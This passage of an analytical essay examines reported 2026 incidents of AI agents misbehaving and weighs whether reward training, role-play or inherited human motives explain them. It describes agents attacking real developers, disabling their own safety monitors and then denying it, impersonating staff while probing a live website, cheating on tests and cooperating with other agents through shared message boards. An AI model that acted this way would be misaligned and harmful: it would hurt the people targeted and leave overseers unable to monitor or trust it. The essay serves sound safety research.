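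One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The Hugging Face attack involved a different company's models, so the readiness to cooperate isn't unique to OpenAI's training. It could come from the human text that all such models learn from, or from similar reward training at both companies.

Whether the agent was playing a role depends partly on whether it thought its victims were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. It apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, it might have thought it was deceiving characters in a game.

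AISI has since tested this, as reported in The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the attack so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked as often as before. It also agreed that attacking would be harmful and then went ahead. When it reasoned incorrectly about whether a target was real or simulated, the errors always favored "simulated". AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

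If the model had attacked because it believed the victims were fictional, evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks. The experiment is fairly good evidence against this explanation, unless the model distrusted the edits. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't playing a persona, since a model playing a ruthless hacker would attack real targets too. The model could also have learned motivated reasoning from human text, since people often reason this way. But reward training would also encourage motivated reasoning if agents lost points for leaving a task unfinished after talking themselves out of a plan.

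### Cases from October 2026

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two smaller cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to send messages on the company's chat app, and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and is considering whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

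The first case looks more like zeal than concealment. According to Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab*, the monitor kept running and saving its results, and only the automatic notices to people stopped. An agent that wanted to hide would have had more reason to stop the recording. The denial in the second case is more worrying, and an AI that disables its monitor and lies about it could be a film character. But the agent may have lost track of what it had removed, and the published accounts don't include the reasoning that could show which happened. Neither case shows any obvious competitiveness or loyalty.

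A later case is weaker evidence about motives because the instructions explain so much of the agents' behavior. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to math problems that didn't exist and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organization behind the math test the problems supposedly came from. The agents were following instructions by persisting, but some also posed as Epoch employees, which nobody had asked them to do. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

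Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists milder attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around website restrictions during tests, none confirmed to have succeeded. Although several companies' models have made such attempts, this doesn't favor any of the three readings, because the companies' training methods have so much in common.

### Familiar goals without the usual restraint

The 2026 cases mostly fit Carlsmith's observation in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (November 2025) that AI misbehavior had so far mostly served goals people can recognize. The agents' goals included passing a test, finishing a job and helping colleagues, and no investigator has reported a goal that people couldn't understand. This counts somewhat against the idea that these agents were pursuing a hidden, alien goal. But it is weak evidence on whether they have *human* motives, because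 the goals were mostly in their instructions, and any system that pursues the goal in its prompt will seem understandable, wherever its drive to pursue goals came from.

The agents' lack of proportion is harder to recognize, since few people would spend days breaking into a company to find out how an exercise is marked. Many of the agents knew that the attack was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. In the terms used for the doctor's copy, they had the concepts but seldom acted on them. One agent, however, called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had originally found the Hugging Face passwords, vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked system because that would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

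### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Carlsmith complains that pessimists count AIs' bad conduct but not their good conduct, which is a reason to count the uneventful runs too. In AISI's test, agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, or 92 percent. The observed rates differed widely between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of their 44. With so few runs, the true rate for those five could still be as high as about 7 percent. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

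The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, then no more than 3.5 percent took part. That figure is too low as a measure of what agents do when they get the chance, because most of the others may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined, but the board attracted agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, so this rate is too high for agents in general. The agents that did not take part were not necessarily honest either. The shared storage also held about 18.8 million entries that were not messages, and the investigators believe, from a sample, that over 90 percent of them were related to cheating on hacking tasks.

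Carlsmith's complaint is fair, and AISI's uneventful runs deserve weight. AISI also reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But a few cases in which the doctor's copy had a new power would be better evidence of what it would do with one than years of good conduct on her ward. In these incidents, the agents' behavior seems to have depended heavily on whether the task looked impossible and whether other agents were already cheating.

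### The missing comparison

All these agents were trained first on human text and then with rewards. We would expect such incidents if reward training displaces inherited motives, but also if models inherit people's willingness to cheat. Nobody tested a model trained only to imitate people in the same situations.

Even that comparison could mislead, because a base model probably couldn't work on a hacking task for days and might stay within the rules only because it lacked the skill to break them. A fairer test would use an imitator trained on records of skilled human hackers, and would give people the same impossible tasks and a shared message board. If the people and the imitator stayed within the rules but a reward-trained version of the imitator didn't, reward training would probably be the cause.

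It may be too late to learn why the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted as they did. About 95 percent of them ran on an internal model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The investigators couldn't question the model, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI didn't include how its behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for future investigations to cover the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

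Researchers could compare versions of a model saved before and after message boards appeared in its training. If only the later versions looked for other agents to work with, rewards probably taught them to. For evidence on the persona reading, a LessWrong commenter has suggested training some models on METR's report with a passage that names and honors the agent that refused to take part, and others on the report without that passage. If the models trained with the passage refused more often in similar situations, that would show that a story about a well-behaved agent can change how models act, but not that stories caused the attack.
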